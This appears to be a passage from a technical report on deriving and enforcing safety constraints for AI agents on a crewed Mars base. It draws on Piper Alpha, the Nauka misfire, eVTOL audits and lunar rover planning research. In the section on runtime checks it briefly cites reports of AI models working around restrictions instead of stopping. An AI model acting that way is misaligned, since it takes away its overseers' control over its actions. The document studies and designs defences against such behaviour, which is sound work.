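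If the reservation expired at its planned end of 20:00 and the service overran, the power agent could get a new one while B was still disassembled. The second condition should prevent this, but only if the measurement is right. It is safer for life support to keep the reservation until someone has confirmed that B works, and for an overrun to trigger an alert to the commander.

The calculation also has to change when the number of people aboard changes. If four visitors arrive, *r* doubles, the crew have 2 hours 10 minutes instead of 4 hours 20, and only 1 hour 10 minutes remains for restoring the scrubber. A safe outage could therefore become unsafe because another team let visitors aboard, so whoever approves their arrival needs to check the reservation too.

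### STPA-Coordination and a drone swarm

Another extension, STPA-Coordination, starts with what people and machines need to coordinate. The analyst examines nine elements, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding, and asks how a weakness in each could lead to an unsafe control action. Johnson introduced the method in a 2017 MIT dissertation. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues later applied it to teams of people and autonomous machines in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2026).

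*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a five-day Norwegian military course for drone operators. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and studied the drones' imagery, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers analyzed voice logs, system messages and observers' notes, focusing on two sessions in February 2024, one interrupted by high winds and the other held under low cloud.

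Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially just after swapping jobs, which delayed tasks. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes overwhelmed operators. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue a task. Stensrud and colleagues propose an interface that shows each task's status and who has authority to command, training in realistic scenarios, and stronger fail-safe software.

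An AI agent that misreads another agent's request as an approval makes much the same error as these operators. The evidence for the remedies is weaker. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the constraints and training directly improved how well operators and drones worked together, but they report no before-and-after measurements.

### Nauka's thrusters at the space station

On 29 July 2021, the new 20-tonne Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. A little over three hours later, its thrusters began to fire. According to *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021), two cosmonauts were in the neighbouring module, preparing to open the hatch.

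NASA reported the same day that flight control teams had noticed the unplanned engine firing, which moved the station out of its orientation. RFE/RL's *Russian Module's Engines Fire Unexpectedly After Docking With ISS* (2021) reports that the station lost attitude control and regained it when another module fired its engines. According to DW's *Russia blames ISS incident on software glitch* (2021), the station was out of position for 47 minutes, and Vladimir Solovyov, flight director for the Russian segment, blamed a short-term software failure.

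Early reports gave the station's tilt as about 45 degrees. *Space station situation with Russian module misfire more serious than stated* (2021) reports that NASA flight director Zebulon Scoville considered the event worse than that, and that NASA later said 45 degrees was the station's position while Nauka's thrusters were still firing. SpaceRef's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM* reproduces NASA's statement that the crew were never in danger.

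A module needs its thrusters to reach the station but must not fire them once it is attached, so at docking, thruster firing changes from what hazard reports call a must-work function to a must-not-work function. With the Japanese HTV cargo ship, the station crew made this change as a definite step, disabling the thrusters before catching the ship with the robotic arm. Nauka's thrusters could still fire three hours after docking. RFE/RL reports that the module was still being integrated into the station's systems at the time.

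A software fault in one module started the event, so an ordinary STPA could have listed it as a single unsafe control action. The whole station was in danger because Nauka could still push against it while the station was controlling its own attitude. The station lacked both a single authority over attitude that covered the new module and a barrier that kept every other thruster off. For two control systems, the constraint might be: *the station may treat a module as safely docked only when it has confirmed that the module's thrusters cannot fire without the station's permission*. An investigator would also want to know who could have ordered the thrusters off when they started firing at 12:45, and how quickly that order could have reached them.

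### Piper Alpha's two permits

On an oil platform, workers need a "permit to work" before starting a job on the platform's systems. A central point issues the permits so that jobs don't conflict (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). A failure of the permit system contributed to the destruction of Piper Alpha in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people.

The Piper Alpha platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that includes propane and butane. On the morning of the accident, pump A was shut down for maintenance, and workers used the shutdown to remove and test its pressure relief valve. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises Lord Cullen's public inquiry, describes separate permits for the pump and the valve, neither of which referred to the other.

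The filing system kept the permits for the valve and the pump apart. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, reports from evidence to the inquiry that the control room normally sorted permits by location. The valve was in one module and the pump on the level below, so their permits belonged in different pigeonholes. Staff normally moved suspended permits to another office and filed them there by contractor.

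The valve was ready too late to refit that day. Workers had loosely fitted a blank plate over the open pipe, where people near the pump could not easily see it. The supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. At the change of shift, the outgoing team mentioned the pump work but not the valve work, and nobody had recorded the valve work in the control room log or the maintenance log.

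Pump B stopped about 10 to 15 minutes before the first explosion, so the platform needed pump A. A production supervisor collected pump A's permit and signed it off, and the maintenance supervisor signed it soon afterwards. According to a debate in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, Cullen believed that the night staff then tried to restart pump A, unaware that its safety valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded at about 22:00. According to Sylvester-Evans, as little as 45 kg of flammable material may have been enough to cause the explosion.

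Investigators had to reconstruct this sequence without the equipment, and nobody who saw the gas cloud survived. They examined other explanations, including that ice-like solids had blocked pump B's pipework, but survivors' evidence pointed against that one. The breakdown between the two permits doesn't depend on the exact source of the leak.

Removing the valve was safe while pump A stayed off, and starting pump A would have been safe with the valve in place. The people starting the pump did not know that its outlet pipe had no relief valve. No rule linked authority over the two jobs, so the supervisors could clear the pump for use without the valve team's agreement. A joint constraint would allow a pump to start only when every permit for that pump, and for any pipe it puts under pressure, has been closed and someone has inspected the work.

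That rule requires a way to find every permit that affects a piece of equipment, whichever team issued it, but teams can use different forms. In Hansard's *Offshore installations*, a minister told Parliament that Cullen thought a single standard permit system for the whole industry was neither necessary nor practicable. An AI-directed base could let each team keep its own procedures, as long as a search for scrubber A finds every job that depends on it.

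Linked permits would still have failed if people filled them in badly. On Piper Alpha, staff often omitted signatures and gas test results, and operations representatives often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the site. Energy Secretary John Wakeham told Parliament that the permit system had already broken down in an earlier accident, for which the operator, Occidental, was prosecuted and fined (Hansard, 1990). An AI agent that consulted such permits could not tell which signatures to trust.

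The platform's fire pumps were a second case in which protecting one team removed another's protection. Staff had switched the diesel pumps from automatic to manual because divers were in the water. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. The Center for Chemical Process Safety notes that a 1983 audit had recommended ending this practice, which was stricter than company policy. The pumps might not have saved the platform, since about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module were blocked. But analysts considering the divers and the fire together would have looked for a way to protect both teams, perhaps by posting someone at the pumps during every dive.

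Neighbouring platforms made the Piper Alpha fire worse because they kept their pipelines to it flowing for 30 to 60 minutes. Their managers knew something was wrong but assumed they would be told if they needed to shut down. Piper Alpha couldn't tell them because the explosion had cut its communications. A rule to shut down when there were signs of trouble and contact was lost would have prevented this delay, but it would also have caused some unnecessary shutdowns.

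## Comparing hand-written permissions with derived constraints

Most missions will already have a list of permissions like Wang's, or a set of flight rules written from experience. Engineers can use hazard analysis to audit the existing list or rules, keep what is sound and repair the rest.

### Auditing a list in both directions

The auditor needs the list, the hazards from the analysis, and the control structure that shows who can command what. For each entry on the list, the auditor records:

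1. the physical action that the entry can lead to
2. the hazards that this action can reach
3. the states of the base in which it reaches them
4. the constraint that should apply.

Step 1 requires the most care when a rule covers only messages, because the auditor has to trace each message to the point where someone moves a vehicle, closes a hatch or cuts a circuit.

The auditor then works backwards, taking each hazard in turn and looking for a rule that would prevent it. Going through the list alone can't reveal a missing rule, because it covers only what somebody thought to write down. Together, the two passes can produce five kinds of result:

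| Result | What the auditor has found | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed but unsafe in some states | The list permits an action that is hazardous in certain conditions | Add the conditions to the permission |
| Forbidden though safety needs it | The list blocks or delays an action that would prevent a hazard | Permit the action, with conditions |
| Hazard with no rule | Nothing on the list would prevent the hazard | Write a constraint |
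| Rule with no hazard | The entry doesn't control any hazard in the analysis | Check the analysis, then keep the rule for its other uses or delete it |
| Expired assumption | The rule made sense under conditions that no longer hold | Suspend the rule and derive it again |

### Four links from the Mars base

The next table applies the audit to four links between teams in Agent Mars. Wang's whitelist contains three of them and omits the fourth. The last row comes from working backwards from a hazard. The audit is an invented illustration, and neither the hazards nor the constraints are Wang's.

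| Link or hazard | Action, and when it is hazardous | Result | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geology to communications (listed) | An engineer moves the relay drone to serve a rover while people on a spacewalk depend on it | Allowed but unsafe in some states | The drone stays in place until the spacewalk lead releases it |
| Geology to AI (listed) | The science rover drives near people on a route nobody has checked, after its backup operator takes over | Expired assumption | The right to request a route check passes to whoever controls the rover |
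| Geology to laboratory (listed) | The laboratory prepares to receive samples; no hazard found | Rule with no hazard | None |
| Life support to maintenance (absent) | A technician starts looking for a pressure leak too late | Forbidden though safety needs it | Life support alerts maintenance directly and copies in operations |
| Someone is shut inside a leaking section | A controller seals the section before everyone is out | Hazard with no rule | Seal the section only after confirming that nobody is inside |

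The first row draws on a scenario in which a spacewalk route crosses a 20-minute radio shadow and the relay drone has to maintain radio contact. Wang's summary of the main participants lists geology, communications and AI but not the spacewalk team, so the people who would lose contact have no obvious part in deciding where the drone goes.

Readers can see the rover's problem only by comparing Wang's whitelist with the table of equipment operators. The rover's primary operator belongs to the geology group, which can ask the AI group directly for help with a route. The backup operator is the sampling lead on the spacewalk team, which has to go through operations. After a handover, the geologist who has stopped driving can still ask the AI group directly, but the new driver can't. The whitelist entry works only while a geologist is driving, and the whitelist doesn't record that condition.

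The absent link matters in Wang's leak scenario, where part of the habitat is losing 0.2 kilopascals of pressure a minute. Life support leads the response and maintenance has to find the leak, but a message between them must pass through operations or command. If people had to leave once the section had lost 10 kilopascals, they would have 50 minutes at Wang's leak rate, and a short detour would do little harm. At ten times that rate, they would have five minutes, and an operations director who took two minutes to pass on the message would use 40% of that time. Wang's router delays this message and never forbids it, but in a fast leak the difference may not help anyone.

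Adding the link would still leave a staffing problem. The technician who specialises in structures and seals is also the spacewalk lead's backup at the airlock. If a leak began during a spacewalk, that technician might have to both patch the habitat and bring the crew in.

The last row needs its own rule. Wang's prompt instructs the agents to isolate the leaking segment and suggests crew members could help locate the leak, so somebody may well be inside when the order to seal it arrives. The prompt includes an instruction to "preserve habitable zones" but doesn't require a headcount.

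### What a derived rule adds

Wang's entry for the relay drone amounts to "geology may contact communications directly". A derived rule might read: *while anyone on a spacewalk depends on the relay drone, communications may move it only after the spacewalk lead has confirmed another radio link, and must return it before that link ends; otherwise nobody could recall the crew or hear them report a suit fault.*

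The longer rule specifies a state (someone outside depends on the drone), a time (after confirmation), a duration (until the other link ends) and an owner (the spacewalk lead). It also includes a reason, so engineers can tell when the rule needs revision. For example, it might no longer be necessary if the base gained a second relay satellite that covered the whole area.

It is easy to write a permission without saying how long the action may last. The air-taxi study by Elizebeth and colleagues also produced a report for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations*. One unsafe control action in the report is an aerodrome keeping an air taxi waiting outside restricted airspace for too long, when the aircraft lacks the energy to wait safely. Telling an aircraft to wait is a normal part of air traffic control, and it becomes dangerous only if the wait continues.

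The same case shows how an assumption can stop holding when the type of aircraft changes. According to the CAA, a helicopter can fly for three hours or more, but an electric air taxi can fly for less than one. A waiting time well within a helicopter's limits could therefore drain an air taxi's battery.

### A regulator's audit of its own rules

For an audit in the CAA's report, CAA specialists checked the 124 high-priority requirements derived from the study's analysis against existing rules. The report defines a gap as a derived requirement that current regulations, policies or procedures don't cover.

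| Responsible organisation | Requirements checked | Gaps | Gaps that also affect today's helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 57 | 17 | 11 |
| Air traffic service | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Air-taxi operator | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Landing sites | 36 | 29 | 8 |
| Total | 124 | 56 | 27 |

A new kind of aircraft that needs new landing sites was likely to reveal gaps in the rules. The 27 gaps that also affect helicopters are more surprising, because helicopters have flown under those rules for years. For example, no rule requires a system to alert air traffic controllers when an aircraft departs from its expected height, speed or route. The 56 gaps are not all equally dangerous. Many of the regulator's own gaps are less serious, such as the lack of periodic reviews for teams that issue licences.

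An earlier phase of the study, on helicopters flying to Silverstone for the British Grand Prix, found some unsafe control actions that the people involved already recognised but had never corrected. The CAA said this was partly because people had treated them as one-off experiences. In one case, pilots waiting to enter the restricted airspace among converging traffic had only one regulatory safeguard against collision, which was to look out for one another. The analysis gave the regulator a documented case for acting on a danger that pilots already knew about.

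The audit had limits that a Mars mission would need to avoid. It looked for missing rules, but not for existing rules that were unsafe, unnecessary or out of date. The analysts also linked unsafe actions directly to losses and skipped the usual list of hazards, partly to make the results easier for aviation experts to follow. That makes it harder to find every rule that controls a particular hazard, such as two aircraft being too close together.

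### The case for a short list

A hand-written list is still useful. A new crew member can read Wang's eleven entries in a minute and remember most of them, and people under pressure are more likely to follow a rule they know than one they have to look up. Reviewing 3,000 derived requirements at five minutes each would take one person 250 hours.

A list also takes little work. One expert could draft eleven entries in an afternoon, whereas Dharma (2025) reported that the air-taxi study took 18 months. The helicopter phase alone needed five workshops with pilots, air traffic staff, regulators and site managers. A small team preparing a simulation or a short test can reasonably decide that a full analysis isn't worth the effort.

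The strongest argument for hand-written permissions is that experts know things an analysis leaves out. The air-taxi analysts assumed that the battery management system was safe and reliable, and excluded fire from their study. Suppose an experienced ground crew had a rule against charging the aircraft with passengers aboard. An audit against this analysis would report "rule with no hazard", and a careless auditor might delete a rule that protects people from a battery fire. The auditor should therefore start by checking the analysis, asking whoever wrote the rule what they were afraid of and adding the answer to the hazards if it belongs there.

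Derived constraints depend on experience too. The CAA's analysts wrote the first list of losses from their own previous work, and pilots, operators and controllers reviewed the results.

A curated list makes most sense where mistakes do little harm and people can correct them, as with the link between geologists and the laboratory. When an entry can lead to a death, keeping it short is a poor reason to omit the conditions that make it safe. One practical compromise is to give the crew a short list and link each entry to its full derived constraint, much as NASA tags the flight rules that control hazards.

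### What ranking can throw away

Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) write in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* that analysing a system as complex as helicopter operations can produce up to a few thousand requirements. Nobody can deal with them all at once, so the air-taxi team ranked the unsafe control actions and then the requirements that would prevent them.

El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, explain how the first ranking works. They multiply the severity of the worst loss, from 1 to 20, by a number for the controller's position in the hierarchy. In their example the regulator gets 6 and the pilot gets 1, because a regulator's decision can affect every aircraft. The products can be odd:

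| Unsafe control action | Severity | Controller's number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility requests landing too late | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| The regulator approves a scheduled flight weeks late | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| The regulator issues an aircraft's certificate too late for a scheduled flight | 12 | 6 | 72 |

A late landing request that could kill everyone aboard scores lower than late paperwork. This multiplied score is only half of the ranking, because experts also rate each action on factors such as how hard it is to detect, and they considered the landing request far more urgent than the two delays. El Badaoui and colleagues acknowledge that using one number per controller may misrepresent a particular action's effect, and suggest scoring actions individually in future. A Mars base that copied the scheme unchanged would give its lowest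 multiplier to the airlock controller, whose commands can kill someone within minutes.

Experts also disagree. Two of them ranked the same pair of unsafe actions in opposite orders. To reduce the effect of such differences, the team varied every rating by up to 10% in a thousand simulated rankings and combined each action's average rank with its spread. This shows how sensitive a rank is to small changes in the ratings, but it can't correct for a danger that all the experts underestimated.

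In the second ranking, each requirement gets a score for how it would work (40% of the weight), whether existing regulations already cover it (30%), how quick it would be to implement (15%) and how little it would cost (15%). Designs that eliminate a cause score highest on the first factor, and training and procedures lowest, which resembles NASA's order of preference for hazard controls. But speed and cost together make up 30% of the score. Chen and colleagues then combine the score with the priority of the unsafe action that the requirement addresses.

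One requirement would limit delays on the radio link to an air taxi. It covers the case where an aircraft is waiting, nearly out of energy, and permission to continue arrives too late. The case scores 140 for severity and the controller's position, close to the published sample's maximum of 160. But its final priority score is 0.00, and the requirement falls into the lowest of five bands.

The zero seems to come from the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues don't print the full formula, but all fifteen of their published scores fit

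*priority* = *K* × (1 − *E*/100), with anything below zero set to zero

where *K* is severity multiplied by the controller's number, and *E* is the experts' score, which is roughly the action's place in a list of 317. The late permission has an *E* of 162.59. If the team used this formula throughout, every unsafe action below about hundredth place scored zero, no matter how many people it could kill.

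The experts had also marked the radio requirement as already covered by regulations. Yet the CAA lists a requirement with the same number among its 56 gaps, which by definition regulations don't cover. It probably stayed on the list because the CAA's team kept some lower-ranked requirements so that every organisation was represented. Chen and colleagues had noticed that this requirement moved more than five places between two simulations and said it needed a closer look.

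Analysts can reasonably use ranking to decide what to work on first, but for a crewed mission they shouldn't use it to decide what to leave out. They could analyse the causes of every unsafe action that might kill someone, and rank only the rest by cost and convenience. An agent would not receive permission for a postponed action until somebody had finished analysing it.

### Rules learned from failures

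A mission could also let an AI model write rules based on what goes wrong. Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, tried this in a spaceflight simulator based on the game Kerbal Space Program. A language model flies a spacecraft that must approach a target while avoiding a guard. Between flights, a more capable model studies recordings, mostly of flights that went badly, and adds, changes or removes rules in a "playbook". The flying model never changes, but it receives a rule in its instructions whenever that rule's conditions are met.

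Each rule has a text, conditions, a description of the evidence and a list of the flights it is based on, which makes it better documented than Wang's whitelist. One early rule applies from 35 seconds into the flight, when the guard is approaching and less than 220 metres away. The spacecraft must then stop moving towards the target and thrust sideways or vertically until the guard is farther away.

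The evidence for the 220-metre figure is a single flight, in which the guard closed from about 230 metres to 16.9 metres in under 12 seconds while the spacecraft kept thrusting forward. The flight shows that carrying on was a mistake that time, but not that turning away at 220 metres would have been soon enough or that 150 metres would have been too late.

Compared with the previous version, the playbook containing this rule increased the average closest distance to the guard from 9.0 to 13.5 metres, but the spacecraft also stayed farther from its target and its overall score was worse. The next version was by far the best for that scenario, and the two after it were much worse again. Even in the best version, the guard came within 30.5 metres on average, so 220 metres is the distance at which the spacecraft should react, not one it manages to keep. Other rules also changed between versions,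 so these figures can't isolate the effect of this one.

In another scenario, the model combined three failures into a rule with two thresholds. At 230 metres the spacecraft mostly stops thrusting towards or away from the target, and at 180 metres it stops this thrusting completely and concentrates on escape. It is hard to tell whether the rule helped, because the paper's tables conflict. The main results for this scenario match figures that the appendix assigns to a different one. The playbook with this rule ranked either first of six or third of five, depending on which label is right.

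The best learned playbooks cut the average penalty score by 82% to 99% compared with the same model without a playbook, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of four scenarios. But in two scenarios, a simple program that steered toward the target did even better.

The penalty score also determines which playbooks survive, and it trades safety against success:

*S* = *d*² + 1,000,000/(*g* + 0.1)

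Here *d* is the closest distance to the target and *g* the closest distance to the guard, both in metres, and a lower score is better. Passing 10 metres from the guard adds about 99,000 points to the score, the same as missing the target by 315 metres. A playbook can therefore make up for a near-collision by getting closer to the target. On a crewed mission, a minimum distance would have to be a constraint that no amount of success could offset.

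To justify the 220 metres, an engineer could start with the physics. The spacecraft needs to react at a distance of at least

*D* = *v* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *v* is the speed at which the guard is closing, *t*₁ the delay before the spacecraft starts to turn, and *t*₂ the time it then needs to get clear. In the recorded flight, the guard closed at about 18 metres a second, so 220 metres allowed 12 seconds. Against a guard closing at 30 metres a second, the same 12 seconds would require 360 metres. The threshold should therefore depend on speed, which the learned rule ignores.

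The engineer would then need flights that start the same way but use different thresholds, with every other rule unchanged. They would also need to count the flights in which a guard came within 220 metres and nothing went wrong, since a model that is given mostly failures to analyse will have few such examples. Carrasco and colleagues tested some playbooks only five times, and five flights without a violation would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate as high as 45%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the engineer would need about 300 flights in a row without a violation.

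A crew can't collect that kind of evidence from real accidents, but a learned rule can still point to a hazard the analysts missed. If an agent on a Mars base proposed a new limit after a near miss, engineers could audit it like any hand-written entry, find the hazard behind it and derive the number again. Until then, the limit could make the agent more cautious, provided it didn't block an action needed for safety.

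## Enforcing the constraints when an AI agent asks to act

Enforcing a written constraint requires a runtime check. This check runs outside the AI model, just before or during an action, and tests whether the action is permitted in the current state. It must work even when readings are old or missing, and it may have only seconds to finish.

### One request, from proposal to confirmation

Suppose the dust storm over the Mars base has eased but power is still short. Two people are working ten minutes' walk from the airlock and have 120 minutes of suit time. The power team's agent wants to switch off the airlock pump for 45 minutes. Its request goes through eight stages:

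1. The agent fills in a typed command, a form with fields for the action, the equipment, the start time and the duration. Each field accepts one kind of value in one unit, so nothing can read 45 minutes as 45 seconds.
2. The check identifies the sender and looks up whether it may give this command. If the action needs someone's approval, the approval must come directly from that person, because an agent's report of it could be mistaken.
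3. The check reads the current state from the suits, the batteries and the pump.
4. It works out the age of each reading. The suit reading is one minute old, and the limit is two.
5. It tests the constraint.
6. It reserves the airlock, so that during the outage nobody can start another spacewalk or send the pair farther away.
7. It sends the command under a permit that works once and expires within seconds.
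8. It confirms the result by measurement. An acknowledgement from the pump's controller isn't enough, because the motor may still be running.

The constraint at stage 5 is the earlier one for the pump, with the length of the outage, *D*, added:

*S*₀ − *a* − *D* ≥ *W* + *P* + *C* + *M*

The left-hand side, the suit time remaining when the outage ends, is 120 − 1 − 45 = 74 minutes. The right-hand side, the total for the walk, the restart, the airlock cycle and the margin, is 10 + 15 + 20 + 5 = 50 minutes. The request passes if the batteries also hold enough energy to restart the pump and run one airlock cycle.

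In pseudocode, the whole test has three possible answers:

```
check(request):
    if the form is invalid or the sender may not give this command:
        return REFUSE

    for each condition attached to the command:
        if a reading it needs is missing or too old: mark it UNKNOWN
        otherwise: mark it TRUE or FALSE

    if any condition is FALSE:    return REFUSE
    if any condition is UNKNOWN:  return OBTAIN MORE INFORMATION
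    if another task holds the equipment:  return REFUSE

    reserve the equipment
    test every condition again with new readings
    if all are TRUE:  return PERMIT
    release the reservation
    return REFUSE
```

The check tests for false conditions before unknown ones because there is no point in waiting for the commander's approval if the suits are already too low. The second round of tests catches anything that changed before the reservation took effect. A refusal should name the failed condition so that the agent can plan around it, and a request for information should name the missing reading.

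After granting a permit, the base has to repeat the test throughout the 45 minutes, because the constraint covers keeping the pump off as well as switching it off.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Designers could put the same test in the agent's instructions, and a capable model would probably apply it correctly most of the time. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where the company's models worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

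Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system in which AI models propose actions and a separate rules engine can veto them. They argue that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never met, and that its assessment of its own work has the same blind spots as the work. Unlike the penalty score in the spaceflight game, the engine's veto is absolute, so a good result elsewhere can't make up for breaking a hard limit.

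An outside check can still fail in two ways. If it relies on the agent's statement that everyone is indoors, it won't catch an error in that statement, so it needs its own access to the sensors. And if the agent can reach the pump by another route, such as a maintenance program that controls the same circuit, the command may bypass the check.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

Engineers have already put an AI model's plans through outside checks before a spacecraft carried them out. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned with Anthropic's Claude models. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. The models used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder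 fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions.

JPL's engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. During the second drive, the rover still chose its own path between waypoints, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows.

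JPL's announcement says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and doesn't mention any changes to it. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by the model's developer, Anthropic, says JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more precisely there.

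Two successful drives are too few to establish a failure rate, and people on Earth had time to review both plans. A crew near Mars could bring a virtual replica of the base but not the team of experienced drivers.

Perseverance's scheduling software, the On Board Planner, is closer to what a base would need because it applies limits on board. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover has used the planner since October 2023. It is a search program, not a language model, and it revises the rover's schedule 16 times a day on average, according to *Trusted AI on Mars*. Operators set the minimum and maximum battery charge, and the planner also manages resources that activities can't share. A JPL presentation shows that it records whether each activity is in progress, succeeded, failed or was aborted. Another JPL presentation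 says that the rover now applies constraints that used to depend on ground checks.

### Acting when the state is unknown

A base will always have gaps in its information. If crews stopped work for every gap, they would get very little done, but ignoring the gaps would eventually hurt someone. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, tested a way to tell which gaps matter. Their program, Thoth, sits between a language model and a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed outpost near the Moon's south pole.

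In one mission, a power unit has tripped. Resetting it doesn't help because a module inside has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory doesn't work either. The only working modules are in units that are still live. Pulling one out would ruin a connector that the rover can't repair, so the flight rules require permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

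Thoth records each fact as true, false or undecided. It starts with a few surveyed facts, such as where the equipment stands, and after that only measurements can change an entry. The inventory and the model's own statements can suggest what to try, but Thoth doesn't treat them as knowledge.

The rover may take an action it could undo unless one of the action's preconditions is known to be false. For example, it can reach for a spare that may not be there, because a failed attempt only wastes some time. After a failure, the rover must measure the doubtful conditions before relying on them again, so it can guess wrong about each one at most once. It may take an irreversible action only when every precondition is known to be true.

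When the model proposes an irreversible action too early, Thoth finds the quickest set of measurements that would settle the open questions in time. Reading a serial number takes 5.7 seconds. Asking Earth takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send its query within the first 616.5. In one run the model proposed asking Earth at 723.5 seconds, which was too late, and Thoth stopped 0.1 seconds later in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. The hold identifies the blocked action and rests on a proof that no policy limited to verified knowledge could still carry it out on that mission.

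Thoth needs no special rule for approvals because it treats permission from Earth as another precondition, undecided until the answer arrives. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the measurements are correct, no irreversible action will run with a false precondition, whatever the model proposes.

### Sixteen lunar missions

The sixteen missions consisted of seven routine repairs and deliveries, six with a complication such as a clogged filter or an occupied delivery stand, one with two faults in succession, and two with wrong inventory records. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned the missions. Huang and colleagues ran it under Thoth's rule on all sixteen. They also ran it on the nine non-routine missions under two older rules from research on automated planning.

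| | Thoth's rule | K-replanner rule | FF-Replan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible action needs | No condition known false; one failed guess at each | Every condition known true | No condition known false |
| Irreversible action needs | Every condition known true | Every condition known true | No condition known false |
| Random trials with a hazardous action | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Successful runs on the nine missions | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
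| Median time, relative to the fastest run | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

*A hazardous action is an irreversible action taken with a false precondition. The random trials in the third row, 21,000 for each rule, used accurate sensors and a search program in place of the language model.*

The proof implies the zero in the first column, so those trials mainly show that the program follows its rule. The runs with the language model and a physics simulation are a harder test. In 58 of these runs, Thoth withheld 23 irreversible actions whose preconditions were still undecided. The researchers had inserted four to test the rule, and the model proposed the other 19 during normal work. None of the 58 runs had a hazardous action, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 5% per run.

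Under the FF-Replan rule, 36 runs produced eight hazardous actions. In two of these, the rover pulled a module out of a live unit. In the other six, it delivered cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up. Six of the eight actions came from the nine runs with inserted proposals, and the other two came from the 27 runs of ordinary operation.

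The cautious K-replanner rule did no damage either, but it could trap the rover, because requiring proof before every action can block the action that would provide the proof. For example, the rover may be holding an item without having determined whether the nearest stand is free. To find out, it must read the label there, which requires an empty gripper, but it can put the item down only on a stand already known to be free. In the random trials with accurate sensors, 328 ended because the planner used up its allowed calls, and in 319 of these the rover had not determined what, if anything, it was holding. None of the trials under Thoth's rule ended this way.

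Huang and colleagues also tested two conventional systems: PLEXIL, which carries out hand-written procedures, and EUROPA, which plans from a hand-written model and passes the plan to PLEXIL. Neither completed any of the seven missions with complications or successive faults, while Thoth completed 20 of its 21 runs on them. Engineers then added the missing cases, which took 39 minutes of work for PLEXIL and nearly four hours for EUROPA. With these additions, PLEXIL completed four of the six missions with complications and EUROPA completed all six. On routine deliveries, the hand-written procedures took about 470 seconds and Thoth took 1,201, so it would make sense for a base to keep its written procedures for the jobs they cover.

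The simulated sensors were wrong 0.72% of the time. In random trials without other injected errors, Thoth's rule led to no hazardous actions at error rates of up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. But these errors were independent. Dust that covered every camera would cause many errors at once. Huang and colleagues leave such correlated problems for later work.

The simulated clock also stopped while the language model was computing. A typical run under Thoth's rule needed 744 seconds of computing, compared with a median mission time of 991 seconds on the nine harder missions. If the clock kept running, the rule would still be safe, because Thoth checks the time just before it acts, but more missions would probably miss the deadline for asking Earth.

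### What counts as reversible with people aboard

Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if the rover can't return to the previous state by itself. They also assume that a reversible action attempted under a false precondition changes nothing. Neither is safe enough for a crew. If a cabin fan is turned off, anyone can switch it back on, but by then the person asleep inside may be hurt.

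A crewed base could treat an action as reversible only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *M* < *t*₃

where *t*₁ is the time needed to notice a mistake, *t*₂ the time needed to undo it, *M* a margin and *t*₃ the time before anyone comes to harm. Suppose the base allows carbon dioxide in a sealed sleeping cabin to rise by 1 mmHg, which would take about 17 minutes. If an airflow sensor would raise an alarm within a minute, switching off the fan counts as reversible. If the sensor is broken, nobody may notice until morning, and the same command needs verified proof that the cabin is empty.

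Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the ground under a rover. Driving is normally reversible, but in 2009 the Spirit rover broke through a crust on Mars, and months of commands failed to free it.

Thoth controlled a single robot, but a base would also have to apply the limit of one failed guess to all its agents together. Otherwise, ten agents could each try once to restart the same overheated pump, and the pump might have to withstand ten attempts.

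### Limits on what passes between tools

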